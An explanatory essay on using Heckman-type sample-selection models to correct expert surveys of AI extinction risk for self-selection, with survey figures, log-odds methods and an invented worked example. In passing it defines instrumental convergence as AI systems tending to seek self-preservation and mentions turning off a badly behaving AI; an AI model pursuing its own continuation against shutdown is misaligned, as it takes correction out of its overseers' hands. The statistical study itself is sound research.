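# Correcting surveys of AI risk experts for self-selection with Heckman-type models

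## Surveys of AI risk experts and the problem of self-selection

Researchers often ask experts how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or permanently end human control over the future. There are no past cases from which to calculate this probability, so researchers rely on the average of the experts' judgements. That average depends heavily on who counts as an expert. People who work full time on AI risk mostly chose the field because they already thought the risk was high. Their average may therefore be higher than that of an equally well-informed group whose membership did not depend on beliefs about the risk.

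Economists have studied this kind of problem, which they call *sample selection*, since the 1970s. It arises when an outcome is visible only for people who passed some filter, and the filter is related to the outcome. The best-known remedy comes from James Heckman, who shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics for his work on selective samples. A Heckman-type model describes both who passes the filter and the outcome, and uses the link between them to adjust the average. Applied to AI risk, it would aim to estimate a *target opinion*, the average belief in a stated population under stated conditions. Nobody appears to have published such a correction for a survey of AI risk.

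### From wages to risk estimates

Heckman's original case was the wages of married women. An economist who wanted to know what a woman with a given education could earn had wage data only for women with jobs. Women without jobs could have earned a wage too, but the data did not include it. In the standard account, a woman takes a job if the wage offered is higher than the lowest wage for which she would give up her time at home. Low offers are therefore missing from the data more often than high ones.

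If five women could earn $8, $10, $12, $14 and $16 an hour, and none would work for less than $11, only three would work. Their wages would average $14, while the average earning power of all five is $12. Interviewing more working women would not help, because a million workers of the same kinds would still average about $14. The bias arises because the decision to work depends on pay. If each woman tossed a coin to decide, the workers' average would be unbiased, however few of them there were. The workers' average can also be too low if the women with the best prospects have the most reason to stay at home, say because their husbands earn well.

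In the AI case, the risk estimate corresponds to the wage, and a career in AI risk corresponds to the job. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand has little reason to spend a career preventing it, so specialists seldom give estimates that low. The parallel is imperfect because nobody can observe the wage of a woman who has no job, whereas a surveyor can ask people outside the field about AI risk. Those people may form their opinions on the spot, however, so researchers must decide before modelling whether those are the opinions they want to estimate.

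### Field entry and survey response

Two selection steps determine whose risk estimates are included in a published average of specialists. The first, *field entry*, is becoming a specialist in AI risk. A researcher who studies discrimination by hiring software and expects human-level AI to be many decades away probably calls herself an AI ethicist, not an AI safety researcher. She is unlikely to attend a conference on existential risk, so a poll of attendees would probably miss her low estimate.

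*Survey response* means answering a survey after being invited to take it. In 2024 the research group AI Impacts, which runs the recurring Expert Survey on Progress in AI, gave AI researchers who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, twelve people used the link, out of tens of thousands invited. Two of the twelve said they declined partly to prevent what they expected such research to lead to. One expected advocacy for slowing AI down, and the other expected attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a complaint similar to the second, from critics who argue that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from the harm AI already does to privacy, labour rights and the victims of discrimination. Twelve replies cannot show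 how common such refusals are, but they show that some people stay out of a survey because of what they believe about its subject.

A model that corrects only for field entry or only for survey response leaves the other selection effect in place. Correcting for field entry requires information about people who never joined the field, while correcting for survey response requires information about people who were invited but did not respond.

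### A survey of specialists

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety, asked the people due to attend for their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to have their answers published. Their median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

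The organisers warned that the respondents behind these figures were a self-selected group of practitioners, and that the sample probably leans towards people who have already concluded that the risks deserve dedicated attention. Selection by entry into the field is strongest here. The sample was filtered further because someone had to decide whom to invite, and the published figures leave out anyone who withheld consent.

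Attendees also interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wondered how much control most people have over their own lives even now. These disagreements presumably explain some of the spread in answers, and correcting for selection would not remove them.

### A survey of everyone who published

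The Expert Survey on Progress in AI selects researchers by their publications. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had recently published at any of five large AI conferences or in one leading journal. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and respondents received $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), published in a journal in October 2025, reports 2,778 participants and a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but still listed its results as forthcoming in mid-2026, so the 2023 figures remain the latest.

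Nearly all participants saw a general question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each was also randomly assigned to receive one of three questions about extinction.

| Outcome in the question | Respondents | Share answering 10% or more | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, supposing such machines exist | 2,704 | 38% | 5% |
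| Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI advances | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| The same, from AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

The median in the third row is twice that in the second, even though loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction and so cannot be more probable than the broader event. No individual contradicted themselves, since different people answered each version. The doubling also exaggerates the difference between their answers, because people favour round numbers, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises from 47% to 51%.

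People can publish machine learning papers without worrying about extinction, so this survey largely avoids the self-selection that affects the Summit's numbers. But people who think AI is very dangerous may avoid building it, in which case AI researchers' average risk estimate would be too low. Nonresponse could also bias the results, since about 85% of the people contacted did not take part.

A large sample does not prevent self-selection. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) had answers from more than 4,000 AI researchers, about 50% more than the 2023 round. AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4%, in a comparison meant to present its own survey favorably. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the respondents as experts in industry, academia and government in more than 90 countries.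 They answered an open question about what worries them most about AI, and the replies led the team to doubt that existential risk is a leading concern among researchers. That is compatible with a median estimate of a 5% chance of disaster, since a person can hold that estimate and still name disinformation first. Among the participants who rated a list of scenarios for Grace and colleagues, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

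### Putting the answers on a log-odds scale

Probabilities are awkward material for a selection model. Such a model adds and subtracts the influence of a person's characteristics, and on a scale that stops at 0% and 100% the sums can produce impossible values. The usual way out is to convert each probability *p* into *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

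A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and the natural logarithm of 1/19 is −2.94. A probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, which gives −1.10. A probability of 50% gives 0, and 95% gives +2.94. This scale has no floor or ceiling, and it stretches out probabilities near 0%, where much of the disagreement about AI risk lies. Moving from 1% to 2% covers 0.70 units, while moving from 50% to 51% covers only 0.04.

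Averaging answers as log-odds gives a different result from averaging them as probabilities. The ordinary mean of 5% and 25% is 15%, but the mean of their log-odds is −2.02, which converts back to 11.7%. Converting to log-odds and back doesn't change the median of an odd number of answers, because the conversion keeps them in the same order. An answer of 0% has no log-odds. Some researchers do answer 0%, so an analyst has to replace it with a small number, and the choice of number can affect the result.

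### Why the gap does not measure selection

The Summit median of 25% is 1.85 log-odds units above the 5% that most versions of the AI Impacts question produced, so the specialists' odds are more than six times as high. This gap is not necessarily the effect of self-selection, so subtracting it may not be a valid correction.

Chance cannot explain the difference between the two groups' answers. The lowest answer at the Summit was 5%, whereas 42% of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%. If 59 people came at random from such a population, the probability that none of them would answer below 5% would be less than one in a trillion. The difference must be systematic, but self-selection is only one possible cause.

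First, the questions differ. The Summit's question set a deadline of 2100 and did not mention AI, so it covered nuclear war, pandemics and anything else that might end or disempower humanity. The AI Impacts questions concerned AI alone, and most had no deadline. Even within a single survey, different wordings produced medians of 5% and 10%, a difference of 0.75 units, or two fifths of the whole gap.

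More than two years also passed between the surveys, and AI advanced a great deal in that time, but this does not necessarily mean that risk estimates rose. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, while the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% and the median stayed at 5%.

The same problem arises with a survey of an audience at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a public event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began, compared with 16.2% for AI researchers in 2023 on the question from which the organisers adapted theirs. The paper names self-selection as one likely reason for the difference. It also lists the different populations, a qualification added to the question, the time between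 the surveys, and the answer format, since the audience chose from ranges while the researchers typed in a number. The data do not show how much each of these contributed to the difference.

Comparing specialists with other researchers within one survey removes the differences in wording and date. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and received 111 responses (about 10%). Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57, while AI safety researchers averaged 1.57. However, the safety researchers numbered about ten at most and came mainly from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Field also warns that people interested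 in AI safety may have been more willing to reply, which would be another case of the survey-response filter.

Even a large and perfectly representative version of that comparison would not show why specialists differ from other researchers. Worried people may enter the field, or work in the field may make people worried. In Field's data, respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation) were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23), which is what both explanations predict. Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, chosen at random from three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article, and found only slight movement towards concern, too weak to establish an effect. This is weak evidence against the idea that arguments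 alone produce the divide, since a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of work on the subject.

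## Deciding whose opinion the correction should recover

Suppose a researcher who works on image recognition puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. If she had joined an AI safety team five years ago, she might now put it at 15%. A survey can record only the estimate she holds in the career she chose. Anyone correcting for self-selection has to decide which of the two estimates to recover, and for which people, because "unselected expert opinion" could mean either estimate and could refer to different groups.

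Statisticians write *Y(1)* for the estimate a person would give today as a specialist in AI risk, and *Y(0)* for the estimate the same person would give today as a non-specialist. The image researcher's Y(0) is 5% and her Y(1) is 15%. Each person has both values, but a survey can record at most one of them, because nobody is a specialist and a non-specialist at the same time.

### Three possible targets

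The table compares three averages that a correction could estimate. *Potential entrants* are all the people who could have become specialists in AI risk, including those who did.

| Target | Whose answers are missing | Filter to correct for |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer of everyone invited | People who did not reply | Survey response |
| Average Y(0) of potential entrants | Specialists, who no longer hold an outsider's view | Field entry, with little effect |
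| Average Y(1) of potential entrants | Everyone who stayed out of the field | Field entry |

The average answer of everyone invited is the easiest target to define, because there is a list of these people and they already hold the opinions to be estimated. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the missing opinions are those of about 15,700 identifiable researchers whom Grace and colleagues reached by email but who did not reply. For a poll of specialists such as the Summit's, though, recovering this average would not correct for self-selection into the field.

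The average Y(0) of potential entrants is the opinion the whole pool would hold if none of them had specialised. Surveyors can ask outsiders for their Y(0) directly, but they can't observe what specialists would think if they had stayed out. Specialists are probably a small part of the pool, so this missing information has little effect on the average. If one potential entrant in ten is a specialist, and specialists would have said 25% anyway while everyone else says 5%, the average is 7%. A good ordinary survey of outsiders gets close to this target without any selection model.

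The drawback is that many outsiders have hardly considered the subject. Only 10.3% of participants in the 2023 survey said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among Field's respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence.

People who complain that specialists are self-selected usually seem to have the average Y(1) in mind, which is what a group would conclude if it had studied the risk as closely as the specialists have but had not been chosen for its beliefs. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* uses the same benchmark when it compares experts' predictions with those of "random people who became well informed". Surveyors can observe Y(1) only for people who entered the field, so this is the target that requires a Heckman-type model of field entry, along with an instrument that affects entry but is otherwise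 unrelated to beliefs.

### Where the comparison with wages breaks down

Heckman's wage model treats the wages of women without jobs as missing because they have no wage to report. People outside the field of AI risk can still state an opinion about it, so an analyst who copied the model unchanged would mark every outsider's belief as missing even if a survey had recorded it.

Discarding outsiders' answers would waste most of the useful data if the target is the average Y(0), the belief people hold without becoming specialists. It is correct if the target is the average Y(1), the belief they would hold as specialists, because an outsider who answers 5% is reporting her Y(0), and only her Y(1) is missing. The opposite error is to average specialists' and outsiders' answers together, which mixes the informed beliefs of one group with the uninformed beliefs of the other and estimates neither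 average.

This gives the survey analyst two advantages over the wage economist. First, researchers can have outsiders study the subject and then ask them again, whereas nobody can give a random sample of people jobs to see what they earn. Second, an outsider's current answer helps predict the one she would give after studying the subject. Someone who says 0.1% today would probably still be below average after a year of reading. To use current answers in a model, however, the analyst also needs to find out what specialists believed before they entered the field.

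### Splitting the gap into learning and selection

The difference between specialists and outsiders has two parts. In log-odds, write *A* for the specialists' average Y(1), *B* for the outsiders' average Y(0), and *C* for the average Y(1) that the outsiders would have if they had become specialists. Surveys can supply *A* and *B*, but not *C*. Adding and subtracting *C* gives:

*A* − *B* = (*A* − *C*) + (*C* − *B*)

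The term (*A* − *C*) is **selection**, the difference that would remain if both groups were equally specialised. The term (*C* − *B*) is **learning**, the amount outsiders' estimates would change if they joined the field. "Learning" is a generous name, because the term covers everything a career in the field does to a person's estimate. That includes the effects of arguments and evidence, but also of years among worried colleagues and a salary that depends on other people taking the risk seriously.

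The target is the pool's average Y(1). If a share *s* of potential entrants became specialists, this average is *sA* + (1 − *s*)*C*, and the specialists' average overstates it by (1 − *s*)(*A* − *C*). When one in ten enters, the overstatement is nine tenths of the selection term, *A* − *C*.

The data determine only the sum of the two terms. In each of the three invented cases below, one potential entrant in ten is a specialist, every specialist says 25%, and every outsider says 5%.

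| Invented case | Specialists, had they stayed out | Specialists now | Outsiders now | Outsiders, had they entered | Average Y(1) of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study raises everyone's estimate | 5% | 25% | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Worried people enter, and study changes nothing | 25% | 25% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Study raises the estimates only of those who enter | 5% | 25% | 5% | 5% | 6% |

A survey would produce the same data in all three cases, yet the average Y(1) is 25% in one and 6% in the other two. Collecting more answers from the same groups would not show which case is true. The average Y(0) is between 5% and 6% in every case, so estimating it requires little modelling.

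Selection can depend on how people respond to evidence as well as on what they believed at the start. Asking specialists what they believed before they joined would therefore miss the selection in the bottom row. They would truthfully report that the arguments moved them from 5% to 25%, which would look like pure learning. But the people the arguments persuaded are the ones who changed careers, and the same arguments would have left the others at 5%.

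### Attempts to read such a gap

AI Impacts tried to interpret a gap of this kind using public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It compared people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, with other AI researchers. *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that the median date among predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people in neither field who were not futurists.

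AI Impacts argued that optimists are more likely to enter AI research, and even more likely to enter AGI research, so the experts' predicted dates are probably too early. It also conceded that expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation for the early dates. Perhaps AGI researchers saw what was coming because they were closest to the work.

The sample contained only 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and six from the group with the 2101 median. The statements were spread over at least twelve years, and all came from people who had chosen to predict in public.

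AI Impacts went on to suggest that the selection bias is probably no larger than the gap itself, about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. Because the gap is the sum of selection and learning, it is an upper limit on selection only if learning does not push in the opposite direction, and AI Impacts itself remarked that expertise could go either way. In the risk example, suppose that outsiders who now say 5% would say 2% after studying the subject. Learning would then be −0.95 log-odds units, and selection would be 2.79 units, about 1.5 times the observed gap of 1.85.

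Could the pattern of answers reveal more than the medians do? Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considered what each explanation would do to the whole distribution of dates:

- If AGI researchers were overconfident about their own project, their waiting times might all be shorter by the same fraction.
- Under selection, their dates should look like the early part of the other researchers' dates.
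- Expertise might produce a narrower band, or rule out some dates altogether.

All of these roughly fitted the data, and Grace concluded that the curves could not settle the matter, which is unsurprising with only 29 statements.

A much larger comparison comes from the 2023 survey, in which Grace and colleagues asked participants how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Of the 1,113 who answered "a lot" or "a great deal", 71% gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, compared with 34% of the 621 who answered "a little" or "very little". The researchers declined to interpret the difference, writing that thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions, but that people may think about it because they are already concerned.

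The published figures also conflict with each other. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, the group's median must be above 10%, yet the same paper lists a median of 5% both for those who had thought more and for those who had thought less. The overall total does not fit either. Across all 2,704 respondents, 38%, or about 1,030 people, gave 10% or more. The two groups would already account for about 1,000 of them, leaving fewer than 30 among the other 970 or so respondents. At least one of the figures is presumably wrong. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could recompute the figures.

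On the questions that asked specifically about extinction, the median was 9% among those who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought less. The difference is 0.63 log-odds units, about a third of the gap between the Summit's median and the usual 5%. Its cause is still unresolved, although its smaller size makes it look safer to use.

Field interprets a similar pattern as the result of learning. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Among the rest, 41% agreed. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But someone who believes that an off switch solves the problem has little reason to read about oversight, so selection would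 produce the same numbers. AI Impacts and Field lean towards different explanations, and neither has data that could rule out the other's.

### Who could have entered the field

Both averages over potential entrants assume a pool of people that nobody has listed. Even the broader population of AI researchers has no register, so O'Donovan and colleagues had to build one for their survey from 43,325 papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024, which yielded 165,226 authors. People who considered a career in AI risk and decided against it are harder to list because they usually leave no comparable record.

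An analyst therefore has to choose a pool, and the choice changes the answer. Suppose, in another invented example, that 1,000 specialists say 25% and everyone else in the pool would say 12% after equal study. If the pool consists of 2,000 people who applied to AI safety training programmes, the average Y(1) is 18.5%. If it consists of 20,000 authors at machine learning conferences, the average is about 12.7%. In reality the 12% would also differ between the pools, because applicants to safety programmes are probably more worried than conference authors.

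Most of the selection has already happened by the time someone applies to a programme, so comparing accepted applicants with rejected ones would correct for the decisions of admissions committees but not for the applicants' self-selection. Applicants would otherwise be a good pool to use, since they plainly could have become specialists and the programmes have records of them.

A very wide pool has a different problem. If it includes everyone with a university degree, the average Y(1) depends partly on what dentists would think after five years in AI safety. If dentists never enter the field, there are no data on this, and the model has to extrapolate from people who differ from dentists in many ways.

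Authors at the large machine learning conferences are a reasonable compromise. They have relevant skills, some of them move into safety work, and surveyors have already compiled their names. But many specialists came from philosophy, policy or other fields and were never in that group. An analyst who picks conference authors should exclude those specialists and say that the result applies only to machine learning researchers. Specifying what counts as entry into the field also helps, because five years of technical research and five years of policy work may lead the same person to different estimates.

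### Whether the correction discards information

Specialists may have entered the field because they noticed something that others missed. If so, their higher estimates reflect better evidence, and moving the average towards everyone else's view makes it less accurate.

Part of this objection disappears once the target is the average Y(1). That average includes what outsiders would believe after seeing the same evidence as the specialists, so it keeps whatever specialists learned from evidence they can share. The correction still removes any advantage that study cannot transfer. If people with unusually good judgement are more likely to see the danger and so to enter the field, the specialists' average is better than the pool's, and the correction replaces it with one that reflects typical judgement.

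For example, a correction in 2015 that treated the whole gap as selection would have moved the AGI researchers' median from 2033 most of the way to 2051. Forecasts have since moved earlier. Grace and colleagues note that the median date for general AI on the forecasting platform Metaculus fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. If AI reaches human level in the early 2030s, the correction would have made an accurate forecast less accurate.

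Epoch AI, a research organisation, provides more recent evidence in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which examined predictions by a group it loosely described as junior AI professionals. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly right. So worried people can be well calibrated about AI progress, at least a year ahead. It is much less clear whether they are also well calibrated about the probability of extinction, since a person can predict capabilities correctly and still be wrong about their consequences.

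Other evidence suggests that the best forecasters are less worried. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues describe, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 4.75% among 15 general experts on existential risk and 3% among AI experts. Among 88 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier questions, it was 0.38%. Those questions resolved within a few years, so the records do not prove better judgement about 2100 either.

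The better reply to the objection is that the correction is meant to estimate how much of the specialists' concern other people would share if they knew as much. If they would share most of it, critics can no longer dismiss the specialists' estimates as a product of who joined the field. The average Y(1) describes typical informed opinion in a stated pool, which is not necessarily the most accurate opinion available. Someone who needs the best possible probability should look at arguments and track records, and may rightly give some specialists' opinions more weight than the average person's.

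O'Donovan and colleagues make a more basic criticism of the 2023 survey, which is that it treats AI researchers as people with "privileged access to relevant knowledge" who can therefore forecast what AI will do to the world. They expect the people closest to a technology to be more uncertain about it than people one step removed, and they think that asking for probabilities hides this uncertainty. Grace and colleagues partly agree. They write that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill, but that familiarity with the technology still puts them among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

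If O'Donovan and colleagues are right, there is much less reason to estimate the average Y(1). The reason to prefer it to the average Y(0) is that specialists know something relevant that outsiders could learn. Without that assumption, a surveyor who wants to know what AI researchers think can use the average answer of everyone invited, and the remaining statistical problem is non-response. Estimating the average Y(1) makes sense only if the surveyor believes that studying AI risk teaches people something about its size, but suspects that the people who chose to study it are unrepresentative.

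## How the Heckman correction is calculated

To estimate the average Y(1) of potential entrants, an analyst has to work out how much the specialists' answers differ from those the whole pool would give as specialists. A Heckman correction estimates this difference from how specialists' answers change as entry becomes rarer.

### The two equations

The selection equation starts from a person's inclination to enter the field, *s*, which nobody can observe directly:

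*s* = *zγ* + *u*, and the person enters if *s* is greater than 0

The outcome equation describes the belief, with *y* standing for Y(1) in log-odds:

*y* = *xβ* + *e*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *z* | Measured characteristics that affect entry, such as age and degree subject, plus a constant |
| *γ* (gamma) | The weight of each item in *z* |
| *u* | Everything else that pushes a person towards the field or away from it |
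| *x* | Measured characteristics that affect the belief, plus a constant |
| *β* (beta) | The weight of each item in *x* |
| *e* | Everything else that raises or lowers the person's estimate |
| *σ* (sigma) | The standard deviation of *e*, in log-odds |
| *ρ* (rho) | The selection correlation, between *u* and *e* |

Each person's weighted sum *zγ* is called their *entry index*. The model assumes that *u* follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person's probability of entry is then Φ(*zγ*), where Φ(*c*) is the share of the distribution below *c*. An index of 0 means a 50% chance of entry, and an index of −2.05 means a 2% chance.

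Once the measured characteristics are taken into account, ρ is the only link between the two equations. For example, worrying about intelligent machines as a teenager probably makes someone more likely both to choose a career in AI risk and to give a high estimate today. No survey measured that worry, so it is part of both *u* and *e*, and it makes ρ positive. If ρ were zero, specialists would be no more worried than other people with the same measured characteristics would be if they had become specialists.

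The list *z* should include an instrument, a variable that affects entry but does not belong in *x*. Whether anyone can find one for AI risk is a separate question.

### Where λ comes from

The analyst wants *xβ* but can observe only the average answer of people who entered. Writing E[ · | selected] for an average among entrants, the outcome equation gives:

E[*y* | *x*, selected] = *xβ* + E[*e* | selected]

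The last term is the selection bias. To calculate it, note that a person enters when *u* is greater than −*zγ*. If *u* and *e* are jointly normal, *e* splits into a part that moves with *u* and a remainder *v* that is independent of it:

*e* = *ρσu* + *v*

The product *ρσ* is the number of log-odds units by which the belief rises, on average, for each standard deviation of unobserved push towards the field. Entry does not depend on *v*, so *v* still averages zero among entrants. That leaves:

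E[*e* | selected] = *ρσ* × E[*u* | *u* > −*zγ*]

The remaining factor is the average of the upper part of a bell curve. It equals the height of the curve at the cut-off, φ, divided by the share of the curve above the cut-off. (The slope of φ(*u*) is −*u*φ(*u*), so adding up *u*φ(*u*) from the cut-off to infinity gives the height at the cut-off. Dividing by the share of people above it turns that total into an average.) Because the curve is symmetric, the result simplifies to the inverse Mills ratio:

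λ = φ(*zγ*) / Φ(*zγ*)

Putting the pieces together gives the equation on which the correction rests:

E[*y* | *x*, selected] = *xβ* + *ρσλ*

When 99% of people enter a field, λ is only 0.03, so there is hardly any bias to correct. It rises to 0.80 when half enter, 2.42 when 2% do and 3.37 when 0.1% do. Few people make a career of AI risk, so λ is large, and even a modest *ρσ* would shift the specialists' average a lot.

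### λ as an omitted variable

Heckman's *Sample selection bias as a specification error* (1979, reprinted 2013) treats the bias as an ordinary case of leaving a relevant variable out of a regression. A regression of experts' answers on *x* alone omits λ, so the other terms in the regression absorb its effect.

Part of the selection bias may show up in the regression weights of other characteristics. For example, philosophers and engineers might hold the same beliefs after equal study, but philosophers might be ten times as likely to enter the field. If ρ is positive, the few engineers who enter will be unusually worried. In a regression without λ, an engineering degree would then appear to make specialists more worried, when it only makes people less likely to enter the field.

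The rest goes into the overall level. λ is positive for every entrant, so with a positive ρ the regression puts the level too high even if all its other weights are right. Toomet and Henningsen (2008), in *Sample Selection Models in R*, demonstrated this kind of error with 500 simulated people, 328 of whom had visible outcomes. They set ρ to −0.7, so the visible outcomes were too low on average. An ordinary regression estimated the slope without bias because the covariate was unrelated to selection, but it placed the whole line well below the true one. A labour economist estimating the return to a year of schooling may be able to tolerate that error, but someone correcting an average risk estimate can't, because the level is the quantity they want.

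### The two-step procedure

Since λ depends only on the entry index, an analyst can estimate it from data on who entered and then put it into the regression. Heckman's procedure has two estimation steps, to which a survey analyst has to add some further work:

1. Fit a *probit* to everyone in the pool, entrants and non-entrants alike. A probit is a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that uses the normal curve, and here it estimates γ.
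2. Calculate the entry index and λ for each specialist, then regress the specialists' log-odds on *x* and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates *ρσ*.
3. Correct the standard errors. The usual formula is wrong because answers scatter less where selection is stricter, and because λ is itself an estimate. An alternative is to bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from the whole pool many times and repeating both steps on each.
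4. Calculate *xβ* for everyone in the pool, take the average, and convert it back to a probability.

The regression can also be used to separate ρ from σ. For each specialist, let δ = λ(λ + *zγ*), which measures how much selection narrows the spread of *u*. The variance σ² is then the variance of the regression residuals plus the average δ times the squared coefficient on λ. Dividing the coefficient by σ gives ρ. This value is not constrained to lie between −1 and 1, and Toomet and Henningsen give a simulated example where it is 1.15.

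Researchers often get the procedure wrong. In *Is the Magic Still There?*, Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007) reviewed 25 articles from the journal *Criminology* that used some form of it. Fewer than a quarter used a probit in the first step, and only three showed clear evidence of having calculated λ correctly. Many seem to have used the predicted probability of selection instead. None discussed corrected standard errors, although Bushway and colleagues found that uncorrected ones could be 10% to 30% too small.

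The most common substitute for the probit was a logit, a similar regression based on log-odds. Bushway and colleagues think this makes little difference unless the probability of selection is close to 0 or 1. The probability of entering the AI risk field is close to 0, so the choice could matter here. The outcome equation should use the log-odds scale, since *y* is the respondent's own probability estimate, but that is no reason to use a logit for entry.

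The method also needs a continuous outcome. If a survey records only whether each person put the risk at 10% or more, adding λ to a regression for yes-or-no answers is not a valid correction. *Sample selection models for discrete and other non-Gaussian response variables* (Azzalini, Kim and Kim, 2018) describes models for such data.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A pool contains 20,000 potential entrants, and a lottery unrelated to their beliefs has made entry easier for half of them. In the half without help, 2% (200 people) became specialists, compared with 8% (800 people) in the half with help. There are no other covariates, so *xβ* is a single number, the pool's average Y(1).

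| | Harder entry | Easier entry |
|---|---|---|
| Share who entered | 2% | 8% |
| Entry index | −2.05 | −1.41 |
| λ | 2.42 | 1.86 |
| Specialists' average log-odds | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| The same as a probability | 29% | 21% |

The lottery was random, so both halves of the pool would have the same average if everyone entered. The specialists' averages differ because entry was harder for one half than for the other. Where it was harder, only the 2% with the strongest push towards the field got in. Where it was easier, the top 8% got in, including many with a more moderate push. If a stronger push goes with more worry, specialists from the half with harder entry should have the higher average, and they do.

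Each column supplies one equation of the form *average* = *xβ* + *ρσλ*:

−0.9 = *xβ* + 2.42 *ρσ*
−1.3 = *xβ* + 1.86 *ρσ*

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.4 = 0.56 *ρσ*, so *ρσ* is 0.71. Then *xβ* = −0.9 − 0.71 × 2.42 = −2.62, which converts to a probability of 6.8%. Without the correction, the average of all 1,000 specialists is −1.22, or 23%.

The corrected figure is the value of the line at λ = 0, which corresponds to a group that everybody enters. If an analyst used the predicted probabilities, 0.02 and 0.08, in the regression instead of λ, the value at zero would correspond to a group that nobody enters. The result would be 32%, which raises the average when the correction should lower it.

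The calculation can also be illustrated with 100 people. Two of them enter even when entry is hard, and they average 29%. Six more enter only when it is easier. The eight together average −1.3 in log-odds, so these six must average −1.43, or 19%. The correction extends this decline to the other 92, who enter in neither case, and estimates their average at about 6%. No specialist in the data resembles those 92 people, so their estimate comes from the assumed normal curve and depends heavily on its shape.

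If the two groups of specialists had given the same average, the correction would have changed nothing. If the group less likely to enter the survey had been less worried, ρ would have been negative and the correction would have raised the average.

The result can also be used to split the gap between specialists and outsiders into selection and learning, which can't be done with raw survey averages. If the pool averages −2.62 and the specialists −1.22, the 19,000 outsiders would average −2.70 after entering the field. Suppose a survey finds that they now say 5%, or −2.94 in log-odds. Selection then accounts for 1.47 of the 1.72-unit gap, and learning for the other 0.25.

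Under the model's normal distribution, converting the pool's average log-odds to a probability gives the median, 6.8%, rather than the mean. If answers within each group of specialists have a standard deviation of 1.3, roughly the spread that the middle half of the Summit's answers implies, then σ is 1.46 and ρ is 0.49. The pool's mean probability would then be about 12%, because a minority with high estimates pulls it up. Anyone reporting a corrected figure should therefore say whether it is the median or the mean.

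### How errors grow

The corrected average depends on the small difference between the two groups, so errors in the group averages become much larger. In this example:

corrected average = 4.30 × (average with easier entry) − 3.30 × (average with harder entry)

The corrected figure is 6.8% when the group with harder entry averages −0.9. It would be 9.2% if that group had averaged −1.0, and 5.0% if it had averaged −0.8.

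With 1,000 specialists and the spread assumed above, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 13%, which is wide but informative. If the pool were 1,200 people with the same entry rates, it would include 60 specialists, about as many as answered the Summit's survey, and the interval would run from 0.4% to 58%. So even an ideal instrument would not produce a useful estimate from a survey of that size unless it changed entry much more than this one does.

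### What data the correction needs

A survey of specialists can supply *y*, but most of the other information has to come from elsewhere.

| Needed | Purpose | In the 2026 Summit survey? |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' risk estimates | Outcome equation | Yes, 59 of them |
| A list of potential entrants that includes people who stayed out | Probability of entry | No |
| The same covariates for both groups | Entry index, and the pool's average *xβ* | No, since only attendees were surveyed |
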